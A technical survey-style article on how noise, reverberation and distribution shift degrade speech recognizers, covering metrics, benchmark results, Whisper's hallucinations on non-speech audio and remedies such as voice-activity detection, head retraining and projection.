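# Noisy inputs to speech and signal classifiers: how recognition fails and whether enhancement helps

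## Signals, noise and the recognition chain

Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into text. The model that does this, the recognizer, is used for dictation, live captions, voice assistants and transcripts of meetings and medical consultations. Related models called classifiers output a label instead of words, such as "normal" or "abnormal" for a heartbeat. Both learn from examples and lose accuracy when a signal has noise, echo or damage that the examples lacked. A common remedy is an enhancement front-end, a separate stage that cleans the signal before it reaches the model.

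According to Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, the first machine that recognized speech was Radio Rex, a toy from the 1920s. Acoustic energy at 500 Hz, which is strong in the vowel of "Rex", released a celluloid dog on a spring. Presumably any other sound with enough energy at that frequency would have released the dog too.

A modern recording passes through several stages before it reaches the recognizer. Suppose a doctor says "no fever" to a laptop on the far side of a consulting room while the ventilation hums. The sound crosses the room, enters a microphone, and goes through the laptop's own audio processing and perhaps a codec and a network. It may then pass through an enhancement front-end. Software then computes features from the audio and passes them to the recognizer.

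### The room and the microphone

The doctor's voice reaches the microphone directly and then again, weaker and later, from the walls and the desk. The hum adds to it. Engineers usually write this as y = h\*s + n, or in full

$$y(t) = \sum_k h(k)\,s(t-k) + n(t)$$

where t counts samples, y is the recording, s is the speech as it would sound without a room, and n is the noise. The room impulse response h is what the microphone would pick up from a single ideal click at the doctor's position. The sum (a convolution, written \*) means that every recorded sample contains the present speech plus scaled copies of earlier speech, and h(k) gives the strength of the copy that arrives k samples late. *Blind Room Impulse Response Identification via Reverberant Speech Spectrum Reconstruction* (2025) adds a convention: h begins with the direct sound, and s carries that sound's delay and loudness. Without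 some such rule one could double s, halve h and get the same recording.

The formula relies on assumptions that can fail in a clinic. *VINP* (2025), which describes a method for removing reverberation, states the usual ones: a single speaker who stays still, a room response that does not change, and stationary noise, meaning noise whose statistics do not change over time. A doctor who turns to the patient mid-sentence changes the room response h, and the sound of a slammed door is not stationary noise.

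The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) states how strong the noise is:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}\ \text{dB}$$

If the speech has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.10 and the hum 0.02, their powers are the squares of these, 0.01 and 0.0004. The ratio of the powers is 25, which gives an SNR of about 14 dB. A researcher who wants a test recording at 10 dB multiplies the hum by 1.58, which multiplies its power by 2.5 and lowers the ratio to 10. Researchers made many test sets in this literature this way, by adding separately recorded noise to clean speech.

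Descriptions of speech as "noisy" should include the signal-to-noise ratio, because studies test very different ranges and a result at one level may not apply at another. *When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025), a test by the Indian company EkaCare on mock medical consultations, calls 10 dB severe and 50 dB mild. In the listening experiment in *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026), 10 dB was the easiest noisy condition and the hardest was −2.5 dB, where the noise has more power than the speech. *Probing Layer-Wise Robustness and Sensitivity of Speech Enhancement Models* (2025) goes down to −10 dB.

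Reverberation, the h in the formula, differs from additive noise. *Single Channel Blind Dereverberation of Speech Signals* (2025) explains that techniques against noise do not carry over to it directly because the distortion consists of the speech itself, so it changes over time and correlates with the speech. A noise suppressor can estimate a steady hum during pauses, whereas an echo comes and goes with the words. One common measure of reverberation is C50, the ratio, in decibels, of the energy that arrives in the first 50 milliseconds to the energy that arrives later. *Probing Layer-Wise Robustness* cites evidence that C50 tracks recognition accuracy better than reverberation time does. A room with a long, faint reverberant tail can therefore be easier for a recognizer than a room with a short, strong one.

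A competing talker's voice is part of n in the formula, but it has the pitch, rhythm and spectrum of speech. If a nurse is talking behind the doctor, nothing in the sound itself marks one voice as signal and the other as noise, so somebody has to decide whose words the transcript should include.

Clipping does not fit the formula. When the input exceeds the converter's maximum value, the converter cuts off the peaks of the wave at that value. This removes part of the speech rather than adding noise that a later stage could subtract, so a front-end that restores the peaks has to estimate them from the remaining signal.

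### Processing that nobody asked for

Software often alters a recording before an application gets it. A test in Firefox's source code, readable on Searchfox, checks that echo cancellation, noise suppression and automatic gain control are all on by default when a web page requests the microphone. W3C's *Media Capture and Streams* (2025), the standard for such requests, lets a page turn noise suppression off "so that the audio is not altered", but the browser decides if the page states no preference. In *Fiddle-of-the-week*, a post on Mozilla's blog, Bruaroey (2017) pointed out that browser audio is tuned for speech and not for guitar riffs or heartbeats, so a heart-sound classifier running in a web page gets audio tuned for speech by default.

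Windows has similar defaults. According to Microsoft's guidance for audio device makers, Windows supplies its own speech enhancement if the manufacturer has built none in. Microsoft also notes that a phone call is meant for a human listener, while a recognizer depends on features that "do not necessarily align to perceptual norms", so audio that sounds good is often, but not always, recognized well. Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26040 (Canary Channel)* describes Voice Clarity, a neural network that removes noise, echo and reverberation by default in applications that use the communications mode. Developers can avoid all this enhancement by requesting the raw mode, which Microsoft's *Audio Signal Processing Modes* defines as a stream with no processing.

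Conferencing software may add its own processing stage. In Microsoft Teams, noise suppression is on by default for every user, and a voice-isolation option also removes other people's voices. Microsoft's *Noise suppression for dial-in participants in Teams audio conferences* (2025) describes the extension of suppression to people who join by telephone, who cannot switch it off.

The Android Open Source Project, by contrast, requires effects to be off by default on the audio source meant for voice recognition, and a phone that suppresses noise there fails the compatibility requirement. But the rule covers only applications that record from that source. The project's sample configuration applies echo cancellation and noise suppression to the source for internet calls.

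On the iPhone, the user chooses the microphone mode. Apple's *Use Voice Isolation, Wide Spectrum or Automatic Mic Mode* explains that the automatic setting blocks ambient noise in calls with the phone held to the ear, and that since iOS 26 people can use the same Voice Isolation in recording apps. In an unanswered forum question, *Can an iOS app programmatically enable Voice Isolation microphone mode?*, one developer reports that an app can read the setting but not change it. This is thin evidence, but it is consistent with Apple's instructions, which tell the user to change the mode in the system's controls.

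A company that runs a recognizer may therefore receive enhanced audio without having chosen it. For example, Chondhekar and colleagues report that EkaCare's medical scribe runs mostly on non-mobile devices with a single microphone, where the operating system often suppresses noise. If the company then adds a front-end to audio that has already been enhanced, it cleans the signal a second time.

### Codecs, networks and the optional front-end

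Transmission can also degrade a signal. Bandwidth loss removes a range of frequencies. A signal with 8,000 samples per second cannot carry frequencies above 4,000 Hz, so it loses much of the hiss that distinguishes "s" from "f". Microsoft recommends at least 16,000 samples per second because its recognizer works at that rate. A lossy codec such as MP3 discards detail to save data, and packet loss leaves gaps where parts of the stream did not arrive.

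These faults come in combination. Saijo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge*, set competitors seven distortions: additive noise, reverberation, clipping, bandwidth limits, codec loss, packet loss and wind noise, with up to five in one recording. Since several of these are neither convolution nor addition, the organizers wrote the task as

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{SE}(F(x))$$

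where F is whatever chain of damage the clean signal x went through and SE is the enhancer that tries to undo it. The front-end in the doctor's chain stands at this point, if there is one. It may aim at s itself or only at h\*s, the voice with its room but without the hum.

### From waveform to features

Most recognizers do not work on the waveform directly. Teaching slides from Charles University (2025) set out the usual steps. Software cuts the signal into overlapping frames of 25 milliseconds, one every 10 milliseconds, fades each frame at its edges, and applies a Fourier transform, which gives the strength (magnitude) and the timing (phase) of each frequency in the frame. The result is the short-time Fourier transform, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. On this grid the signal model becomes approximately

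$$Y(f,t) \approx \sum_{l} H_l(f)\,S(f,t-l) + N(f,t)$$

where t now counts frames. Read along one frequency, the formula shows reverberation as a smear: energy from a loud vowel spills into the frames of the quiet consonant after it.

The next step drops the phase and sums the energy within triangular filters spaced along the mel scale. The filters are closer together at low frequencies than at high ones, roughly matching human hearing. Taking the logarithm of each sum gives log-Mel features. Chondhekar and colleagues report that Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recognizer, takes 80 such channels as input. At 100 frames per second, that is 8,000 numbers per second of speech. Some recognizers, such as wav2vec2, instead learn their own features from the waveform.

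Because the features are logarithms of energy, moderate noise barely changes them in the loud parts of speech but masks the quiet parts, where many of the distinctions between words lie. Suppose the speech energy in some channel is 1 during a vowel and 0.001 during a faint consonant, and the hum adds 0.01 to both. The feature for the vowel rises by 0.04 dB and the feature for the consonant by more than 10 dB.

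### Three families of recognizer

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is the simplest of the common designs. For each frame, an encoder network assigns a probability to each letter or word piece and to a "blank". Decoding merges repeats and then deletes the blanks. Training adds up the probabilities of all label sequences that reduce to the correct transcript in this way, so nobody has to mark where each letter begins. De Oliveira and colleagues note that CTC does not model how one output depends on another. Such models make linguistic mistakes and often need an external language model, which models which words tend to follow others.

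A transducer builds in some of that knowledge. A second network processes the text produced so far, and the system combines that network's output with the encoder's to choose the next piece of text as it moves through the audio in order. NVIDIA's Parakeet is an example.

Attention encoder-decoders, of which Whisper is the best known, do not have to move forward in step with the audio. The decoder produces text one piece at a time, and for each piece it weighs all the earlier text and any part of the encoded recording. This makes translation possible. It also gives these models the strongest built-in language model, strong enough that they can produce fluent text the audio does not support, known as hallucinations. Some newer systems rely even more on a language model. EkaCare's Parrotlet-a, for example, joins Whisper's encoder to MedGemma, a language model with four billion parameters.

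The model families differ little in accuracy on clean speech. On the clean test set of LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read audiobooks, de Oliveira and colleagues list word accuracies of 96.1% for QuartzNet, a small CTC model, 97.8% for wav2vec2, a larger one, and 98.3% for Parakeet. A buyer would learn almost nothing from these figures alone about how the models would perform in a clinic.

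### Distribution shift in a quiet room

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Noise is one cause among several. With x for the audio and w for the words, the training data follow some joint distribution

$$p(x,w) = p(w)\,p(x \mid w)$$

and either factor can change. Noise changes the second, the way given words sound. So does an unfamiliar accent or a microphone with a different frequency response, even in a silent room. Drug names change the first factor, the words themselves, and a model with a strong built-in language model may then favour a commoner word that sounds similar. A noise suppressor does nothing about an accent or a drug name. It can even add a shift, if the recognizer never met its artifacts in training.

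Chondhekar and colleagues offer indirect evidence. They compared four recognizers on 500 recordings of mock consultations. Parrotlet-a, which EkaCare had trained for English in Indian healthcare, made the fewest errors in every condition, including on the original recordings without added noise. A natural explanation is that its training suited the speakers' accents and vocabulary. But EkaCare was testing its own model on speech from its own employees, and Parrotlet-a also differs from the other recognizers in architecture, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

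### Counting errors and scoring sound

Word error rate (WER) compares the output with a reference transcript. One finds the smallest number of edits that turns the reference into the output and divides by the length of the reference:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

S counts substituted words, D deleted words, I inserted words, and N the words in the reference. If the doctor says "no fever" and the recognizer outputs "no fever no fever no fever", the four insertions against two reference words give a WER of 200%. De Oliveira and colleagues saw Whisper repeat words in such loops and reach a word accuracy (one minus WER) of −2061%.

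A few transcripts like that can badly distort an average. When the same researchers compared one English-only version of Whisper with human listeners, utterance by utterance, the correlation was 0.82 with negative accuracies set to zero and 0.32 with them left in. WER also depends on text normalization, since "5mg" and "five milligrams" count as different unless a rule equates them. Chondhekar and colleagues report a variant, semantic WER, with many such rules, so their figures are not directly comparable with plain WER elsewhere. WER also doesn't account for the importance of each word. If the output is just "fever", the error counts as a single deletion even though it reverses the finding.

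Other measures score the sound and ignore the transcript. The scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio (SI-SDR) compares an enhanced signal ŝ with the clean original s:

$$\text{SI-SDR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert \alpha s\rVert^2}{\lVert \alpha s-\hat{s}\rVert^2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\hat{s}^{\top}s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}$$

The factor α adjusts the volume of the original to fit the output, and any remaining difference counts as error, whether it is leftover noise or damage to the voice. PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality) passes both signals through a model of hearing and predicts a listener's rating; POLQA is its successor. STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) measures how closely the rise and fall of energy in each frequency band of the output correlates with that of the original. Its relation to the share of words people understand is non-linear and varies between datasets,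 so a score of 0.75 does not mean that listeners understand three words in four.

SI-SDR, PESQ and STOI all need the clean original, which researchers have when they add the noise themselves but usually lack for recordings from a real clinic. Reference-free quality scores such as DNSMOS, UTMOS and SCOREQ come from neural networks that estimate how good the processed audio sounds from that audio alone. SCOREQ, for instance, is a version of wav2vec2 fine-tuned on human ratings.

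Those ratings are mean opinion scores (MOS), which average the grades from 1 to 5 that listeners give a clip. Saijo and colleagues collected theirs through Amazon Mechanical Turk, using the standard ITU-T P.808 procedure, and only for English. A rater who hears one pleasant clip can't tell that the doctor said a different word, nor can a network that imitates the rater. Partly for this reason, the challenge ranked its entrants on fourteen measures, including character accuracy and similarity to the original speaker's voice.

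## How speech recognizers fail under noise and distribution shift

A recognizer has to weigh how well a candidate transcript fits the sound against how likely those words are in the first place. Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$p(w \mid x) \propto p(x \mid w)\,p(w)$$

where x is again the audio and w the words. Most modern networks learn the left-hand side directly and never compute the two factors separately, but the formula is still a good guide to what noise does to them.

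Suppose the doctor says "she can't swallow", and "can" is four times as common as "can't" in that position. In a quiet room, the burst of the final "t" makes "can't" fit the sound 100 times better than "can", so the recognizer chooses "can't" at odds of 25 to 1. If the ventilation hum covers the burst, "can't" may fit the sound only twice as well. The recognizer then chooses "can" at odds of 2 to 1 and produces a fluent transcript that means the opposite of what the doctor said.

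Different types of speech recognizer make different errors when they lose the same evidence. A CTC model tends to output a blank when no letter has much support, so it drops letters and short words. The remaining text may be misspelled but usually resembles the sound. A transducer, which also takes the preceding text into account, is more likely to substitute a real word. An attention encoder-decoder can stop early and delete the rest of a sentence, repeat a phrase many times, or insert text that is plausible in the language but does not match the recording.

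*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of transcription errors by attention models. A small version of Whisper turned "hungry action hippos fruit" into "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?", which is wrong but close in sound. Whisper large-v3 turned "ripped ocean jumper" into "Thank you." A model from Meta's SeamlessM4T family replaced a sentence about a band's new album with repeated text about "the oldest". WER does not distinguish between these kinds of failure and gives them scores of 75%, 100% and 130%.

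### Speech Robust Bench

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tested about twenty English recognizers and a handful of Spanish ones in 114 conditions. The scores are out of date, since the largest Whisper model tested is large-v2 and OpenAI has since released large-v3, but the comparison between kinds of damage is still useful.

For most of the conditions, the researchers took clean audiobooks and TED talks and added noise or echo, applied filters, changed the speed or pitch, or added adversarial noise, which an attacker computes to cause errors. Other conditions use real recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties. The simulated damage has four levels of severity. According to the benchmark's table of settings, the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 30 dB to 0 dB in steps of 10, reverberation time ranges from 0.27 to 1.33 seconds, and speed ranges from 1.25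 to 2 times normal. The main text gives 10 to 40 dB for environmental noise, so it is unclear whether the hardest level was 0 or 10 dB, a large difference for a recognizer.

The score is the rise in WER over clean speech, divided by a measure of difficulty:

$$\mathrm{NWERD}_s = \frac{\mathrm{WER}(X_s) - \mathrm{WER}(X)}{D_s}$$

Here X is the clean speech, X_s is the speech in condition s, and D_s is an estimate, from DNSMOS and PESQ, of how much worse the audio sounds. Dividing by D_s makes errors in mild conditions count for more. It also means that the scores are not percentages of words and that they depend on the assumption that audio which sounds worse is harder to recognize.

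| Recognizer | WER, clean (%) | White noise | Environmental noise | Echo and room response | Distant microphone, real gatherings | Average of nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 40.9 | 13.0 |
| Parakeet transducer, 1.1B | 5.9 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 11.8 | 48.3 | 15.0 |
| Whisper medium | 7.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 41.8 | 15.4 |
| Parakeet CTC, 1.1B | 6.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 13.5 | 44.6 | 15.9 |
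| Canary 1B | 6.0 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 15.3 | 45.7 | 17.5 |
| wav2vec2 large | 9.7 | 26.0 | 19.0 | 37.3 | 77.3 | 42.4 |

Every numeric column after the first shows normalized rises, so lower is better. NVIDIA's Canary led a public leaderboard of recognizers at the time but came fifth here, mostly because of echo, real room responses, and changes of speed and pitch. Whisper large-v2 was tenth on that leaderboard and first here. Across all the models, those with fewer errors on clean speech also tended to be more robust, but among the top five, the model with the lowest clean WER was not the most robust.

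Larger models were more robust than smaller ones, both overall and within the Whisper, Parakeet and wav2vec2 families, though not among the HuBERT models. The number of hours of training data made little difference. This seems to contradict the usual explanation, repeated in the survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), that Whisper is robust because it learned from massive and diverse data. The two can be reconciled if variety matters more than hours. Shah and colleagues could not inspect Whisper's training data, but they suspect from the scores that it included film or music soundtracks and speech from many kinds of room.

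Transducers did better as a group than CTC models on everything except adversarial noise, where CTC models did best. The difference may not be due to the designs themselves, because most of the CTC models tested are older wav2vec2 and HuBERT systems. The two Parakeet models allow a fairer comparison because they have the same maker and size, and the gap between them is smaller (15.0 against 15.9).

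### Gaps between languages and speakers

Recognizers that handle several languages were generally more robust in English than in Spanish. Across the seven categories tested in both languages, Whisper large-v2 averaged 5.9 in English and 11.9 in Spanish (lower is better). With environmental noise, it scored 3.1 and 12.3. Its overall averages are 13.0 in English and 11.9 in Spanish, but the English average includes meetings and dinner parties, which the Spanish test lacks. Whisper did better in Spanish only on accents.

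Canary had the lowest WER on clean Spanish audiobooks, 3.2%, but its WER rose by 205 percentage points on accented Spanish. More than half of those errors must be insertions, because substitutions and deletions together cannot exceed the number of words spoken.

Recognizers make many errors even on clean speech in languages with less training data. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) reports that Whisper, without further training, had error rates of 70% to 120% on clean Javanese and Sundanese.

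The benchmark paper's results for women and men are mixed, although Shah and colleagues summarize them in one sentence as showing that most models are less robust for women. They computed the logarithm of the ratio of female to male speakers' WER. On average, the models did worse for women on LibriSpeech and the Spanish audiobooks, and worse for men on TED talks, Common Voice (a collection of volunteers' recordings) and meetings. Because the direction changes with the data set, the cause may be who was recorded and how, and one cannot conclude that noise in general harms one sex more.

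The evidence on speech disorders is more consistent. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited six popular recognizers. All six did worse for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, than for a control group.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Current recognizers still lose accuracy in noise, but how much depends heavily on the kind and level. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a test for British financial voice assistants, reports average WER across a set of recent models: 6.0% on clean speech, 9.8% with reverberation, 11.8% with noise, 12.9% over a simulated telephone line, 20.0% with overlapping speech, and 28.6% with several kinds of damage combined. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR held up best, while Whisper Turbo, a version of Whisper with a much smaller decoder, lost the most accuracy in the combined condition. Real recordings tend to combine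 several faults, so the 28.6% figure is probably the most relevant one for a clinic.

The level of the noise matters more than its mere presence. *The Talking Robot* (2026), a paper on communication between robots, measured Whisper's character error rate, which is WER computed on characters, for a synthetic voice in mixed noise:

| SNR | Clean | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
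| Character error rate (%) | 0.1 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 35.8 | 64.5 | 89.2 |

The error rate rises nearly fivefold as the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 5 to 0 dB. This test used only one synthetic voice, and the exact level at which errors start to rise steeply will differ for real speakers. But *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) also found that white noise at 10 dB had little effect on overall WER, while reverberation raised it for some models. For these recognizers, an enhancement front-end has little room to reduce errors at 10 dB and much more at 0 dB.

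Fast speech may cause more recognition errors than noise does. *PAREDA* (2026) presents a set of conversations between speakers with different accents and tests three recognizers on them. When the speech was played 1.5 times faster, the error rate of OpenAI's Whisper service rose from about 18% to 26% for Australian speakers and from 10% to 15% for Indian speakers. For all three recognizers, speeding up the speech raised errors more than adding white noise did.

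Audio-language models, which connect an audio encoder to a large language model, can do well on one noise test and poorly on other recordings. Atwany and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio, which has seven billion parameters. Its WER was 2.0% on LibriSpeech and 2.3% on a noisy version, the lowest of all the models on both. But its WER was 35.3% on recordings of court hearings, compared with 18.8% for Whisper large-v3, and 47.4% on conversational speech, compared with 15.5%. *RSA-Bench* (2026) tests such models more broadly, on six tasks with sounds from four kinds of real environment, and describes real-world noise as a stubborn problem for them.

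### Why added noise is a weak guide to real recordings

Whisper large-v3 also made far more errors in new settings than under added noise. Adding noise to LibriSpeech raised its word error rate from 2.2% to 2.6%, but the rate was 19.2% on real medical dialogues and 23.4% on meetings. A change of setting alters the speaker, microphone, vocabulary and style of speech together, all of which stay the same when noise is added to a recording.

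In Speech Robust Bench's results, the Parakeet transducer degraded the least of the top five recognizers in white noise and the most with a distant microphone at real gatherings. The white-noise test did separate wav2vec2, which was poor in both conditions, from the rest, but it did not help to choose between good models.

Researchers on image recognition have studied this problem in more detail. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked which sets of artificial damage best predict how image classifiers cope with unfamiliar real pictures, drawings and viewpoints. They started from 40 corruptions, such as blur, noise and rotation, and measured how far any two of them, a and b, overlap:

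$$O_{a,b} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_b^{A}-R_b^{0}}{R_b^{B}-R_b^{0}} + \frac{R_a^{B}-R_a^{0}}{R_a^{A}-R_a^{0}}\right)\right\}$$

R is a model's accuracy on corrupted images as a share of its accuracy on clean ones. The subscript gives the corruption in the test, and the superscript gives the model. Model A is trained on corruption a, model B on corruption b, and model 0 on clean images only. If training on noise recovers 6 points on blurred images, and training on blur recovers 10, the first fraction is 0.6. A high overlap means two corruptions test nearly the same weakness.

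Laugros and colleagues then grouped the corruptions into six categories by their overlaps and checked the grouping on 21 other models. The average correlation between robustness to two corruptions was 0.67 when they came from the same category and 0.10 when they came from different ones. A model's robustness to blur therefore barely predicts its robustness to a change of colour.

Next they built thousands of benchmarks from these categories and correlated the scores with robustness on five sets of natural images. With six corruptions per benchmark, the mean correlation was 0.668 when all came from two categories and 0.716 when each came from a different one. With twelve corruptions, the correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680 as the corruptions became less evenly spread across categories. Larger benchmarks also correlated better, reaching 0.748 with eighteen corruptions spread evenly over the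 six categories. Two established benchmarks averaged 0.702 and 0.650, though they correlated better than the new ones with robustness on ImageNet-V2, a set that closely imitates the original test images.

Even a correlation of 0.748 accounts for only about 56% of the variation between models. Applying this to speech is an analogy, but the reasoning carries over. A test that adds ten types of background noise at four levels has forty conditions, but they may all belong to one category. *NOPE-HYPE* (2026) provides some direct evidence from speech. Whisper and SeamlessM4T models trained on speech with white noise did clearly worse in real environments than models trained on speech with real noise.

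### Text for audio without speech

When a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, and anything else is a hallucination. In terms of Bayes' rule, the sound is then equally likely given any words, so a decoder that has learned to produce fluent text may output whatever is most common in its training data.

The best-known study, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), tested Whisper on more than 13,000 clips of speech with gaps from AphasiaBank, a research collection on aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts (roughly 130) contained whole phrases or sentences with no basis in the audio. Of these, 38% (about 50) were potentially harmful because they described violence, made up associations or implied a false authority. Transcripts with invented text were more common for speakers with longer pauses.

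The one per cent rate applies to short clips, so a longer recording is more likely to contain an error. If a consultation consisted of 100 such clips and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one invented passage would be 63%. Hospitals were using Whisper by then, and Fortune (2024) reported that it was built into systems ranging from call centres to voice assistants.

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, tested Whisper large-v3 on audio without speech. They collected 301,317 files of environmental sound, artificial noise and silence, excluding any whose labels suggested speech, singing or music. The model output words or numbers for 121,378 of them, or 40.3%. About a quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and another tenth "thanks for watching". Subtitle credits also appeared, which suggests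 that the training data included video subtitles.

The sound itself had surprisingly little influence on the text Whisper produced. When the researchers cut or extended 200 files to fixed lengths, the share with invented text was 52.1% at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty. The same file often produced different text at different lengths. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows, and the researchers suspect that its rules for longer recordings add to the problem.

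They also attached sounds to 80 speech recordings that Whisper had transcribed without error. They detected hallucinations in 0.3% of the files with one second of sound before or after the speech, and in 44.5% with thirty seconds. Continuing the noise under the speech made little difference. Silence was nearly as bad as noise, with hallucinations in 17.1% of files overall, compared with 21.1% for noise. This matters for enhancement because even a front-end that removed the noise perfectly would leave silence in the gaps. They tried a neural denoiser, DCCRN, and mention briefly that it did not help.

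Published hallucination rates for Whisper vary so much that they are almost useless without knowing what each paper counted. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 99.97% for large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 short city sounds, counting any output at all. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports 76.08% for the same model and sounds, counting only what remained after Whisper's own filter for non-speech. The rate also depends on whether punctuation counts. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) found that large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 silent clips and at least a full stop for every one.

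Other recognizers have the problem to different degrees. A CTC model that Wang and colleagues tested on the same city sounds produced text for 13.52% of them. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on whispered speech rather than the Whisper model, reports rates on a set of noise recordings of 25.2% for both Qwen3-ASR and ByteDance's Seed-ASR, 29.3% for FunASR and 35.5% for a version of Qwen2-Audio. The paper's own system scored 4.5%, on a test set that its developers had assembled. Replacing Whisper with a newer recognizer based on a language model therefore does not remove the risk.

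Ordinary test sets barely reveal these failures. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips on which a recognizer looped or wrote words where a speech detector found no speech. He kept 54.70% of the clips from AudioSet, which consists of unedited YouTube sound, but only 0.41% from GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube and podcasts. The rates differ because GigaSpeech's recordings had been cut to the parts with speech.

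### What word error rate hides

Atwany and colleagues looked for invented text in transcripts of speech, where it is harder to identify. They took 1,000 examples from each of about a dozen data sets and had a language model, GPT-4o mini, compare each transcript with the reference. Their hallucination error rate is the share of examples that the model labelled as hallucinations.

Whisper large-v3 had similar WERs on the medical dialogues (19.2%) and the court hearings (18.8%), but its hallucination rate was 4.5% on the dialogues and 15.4% on the hearings. On the medical dialogues, Qwen2-Audio had a somewhat higher WER than Whisper (25.5%) but five times the hallucination rate (22.8%). A high WER also doesn't always mean many hallucinations. Whisper's WER on air-traffic recordings was 65.3%, largely because of text normalization differences, such as "23" in the output where the reference had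 "two three".

To test the link with distribution shift, the researchers compared each data set with LibriSpeech by the distance between a model's internal representations:

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left\lVert \mathbb{E}[h_l^{s}] - \mathbb{E}[h_l^{t}]\right\rVert_2^2$$

where L is the number of layers and h the representation at layer l of the source data s (LibriSpeech) or the target data t. The further a data set lay from LibriSpeech, the more the hallucination rate rose, with a correlation of up to 0.91, slightly stronger than for WER. The correlation rests on about a dozen data sets, which differ in accent, vocabulary and recording quality all at once, so it cannot say which of these is responsible. The formula as printed also compares only averages, though the measure normally includes the spread and shape of the distributions.

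Artificially degrading the audio also increased hallucinations. In the Whisper and SeamlessM4T models, pitch and tempo changes raised both error measures by about 242%, and white noise raised them by about 142%. For wav2vec2, the hallucination rate rose by only 50%. Models of this type, which have no text decoder, had the fewest hallucinations relative to their WER on several data sets.

These rates depend on the judge. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 71% of a sample of bad transcripts, and GPT-4o mini agreed with a human on 60%. The judge also marked 100% of the outputs of HuBERT, a CTC model, as hallucinations on adversarial noise, which looks doubtful because a model of this kind is more likely to produce garbled letters than fluent sentences. Comparisons between similar models on the same data are more reliable than the absolute figures.

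### Remedies and their costs

The oldest remedy is voice-activity detection, in which a small separate model finds the parts with speech and passes only those to the recognizer. In a test with sounds attached to speech, Barański and colleagues measured a WER of 104.8% without any remedy, almost all of it from invented text. The detector Silero reduced it to 8.0%.

However, a detector's usefulness depends on how well it tells speech from noise. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of 61% for Silero on ESC-50, a set of environmental sounds, which would let about four in ten noise clips through. A detector can also discard speech, such as a quiet "no" under a loud fan, so that the recognizer never receives it.

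One can also filter the transcript afterwards. Barański and colleagues removed loops and a list of typical invented phrases, which reduced WER to 17.1%, or to 6.5% when combined with Silero. But they had to leave "thank you", the most common hallucination, off the list because people really do say it. Such lists also transfer poorly. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built one from other recordings, Whisper's hallucination rate on ESC-50 fell only from 44.25% to 38.75%.

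Wang and colleagues changed the model itself. Each layer of Whisper's decoder has 20 attention heads, parallel units that select what the layer uses from the text so far. They switched off one head position at a time, in all layers, and counted the hallucinations on UrbanSound8K. Switching off the three worst positions together reduced the hallucination rate from 99.97% to 24.10%, but raised WER on clean LibriSpeech from 2.12% to 3.57%. So they instead left the heads on and retrained only those three positions on 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. This reduced the hallucination rate to 15.51% and raised WER by less than 0.1 percentage points. Retraining the whole decoder this way nearly eliminated hallucinations, but WER rose to 100% and the model could barely recognize speech.

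The projection method of Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala needs no retraining. They collected the decoder's internal states for noise clips that led to invented text and for noise clips that correctly led to none. From the differences they computed a few directions in which the two groups diverge most. During recognition, the method removes the part of each state h that lies along these directions:

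$$h' = h - \alpha\,(hB^{\top})B$$

The rows of B are the directions (four for large-v3), and α sets the strength. The projection raises Whisper's estimated probability that a clip contains no speech, and Whisper discards the clip if that probability exceeds 0.6. In the gated version, the projection applies only if the original probability was at least 0.05, which leaves most clear speech unaffected.

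The following figures are for Whisper large-v3. The two research groups counted hallucinations differently and started from different baselines, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Remedy | Non-speech clips with text (%) | WER, LibriSpeech clean (%) | WER, LibriSpeech other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining three heads | 99.97 → 15.51 | 2.12 → 2.19 | 4.07 → 4.13 |
| Gated projection | 47.2 → 4.1 | 4.06 → 6.17 | 5.87 → 6.57 |
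| Projection on every clip | 47.2 → 0.9 | 4.06 → 12.95 | 5.87 → 13.13 |
| Voice-activity detection (WhisperX) | 47.2 → 5.2 | 4.06 → 2.67 | 5.87 → 4.74 |

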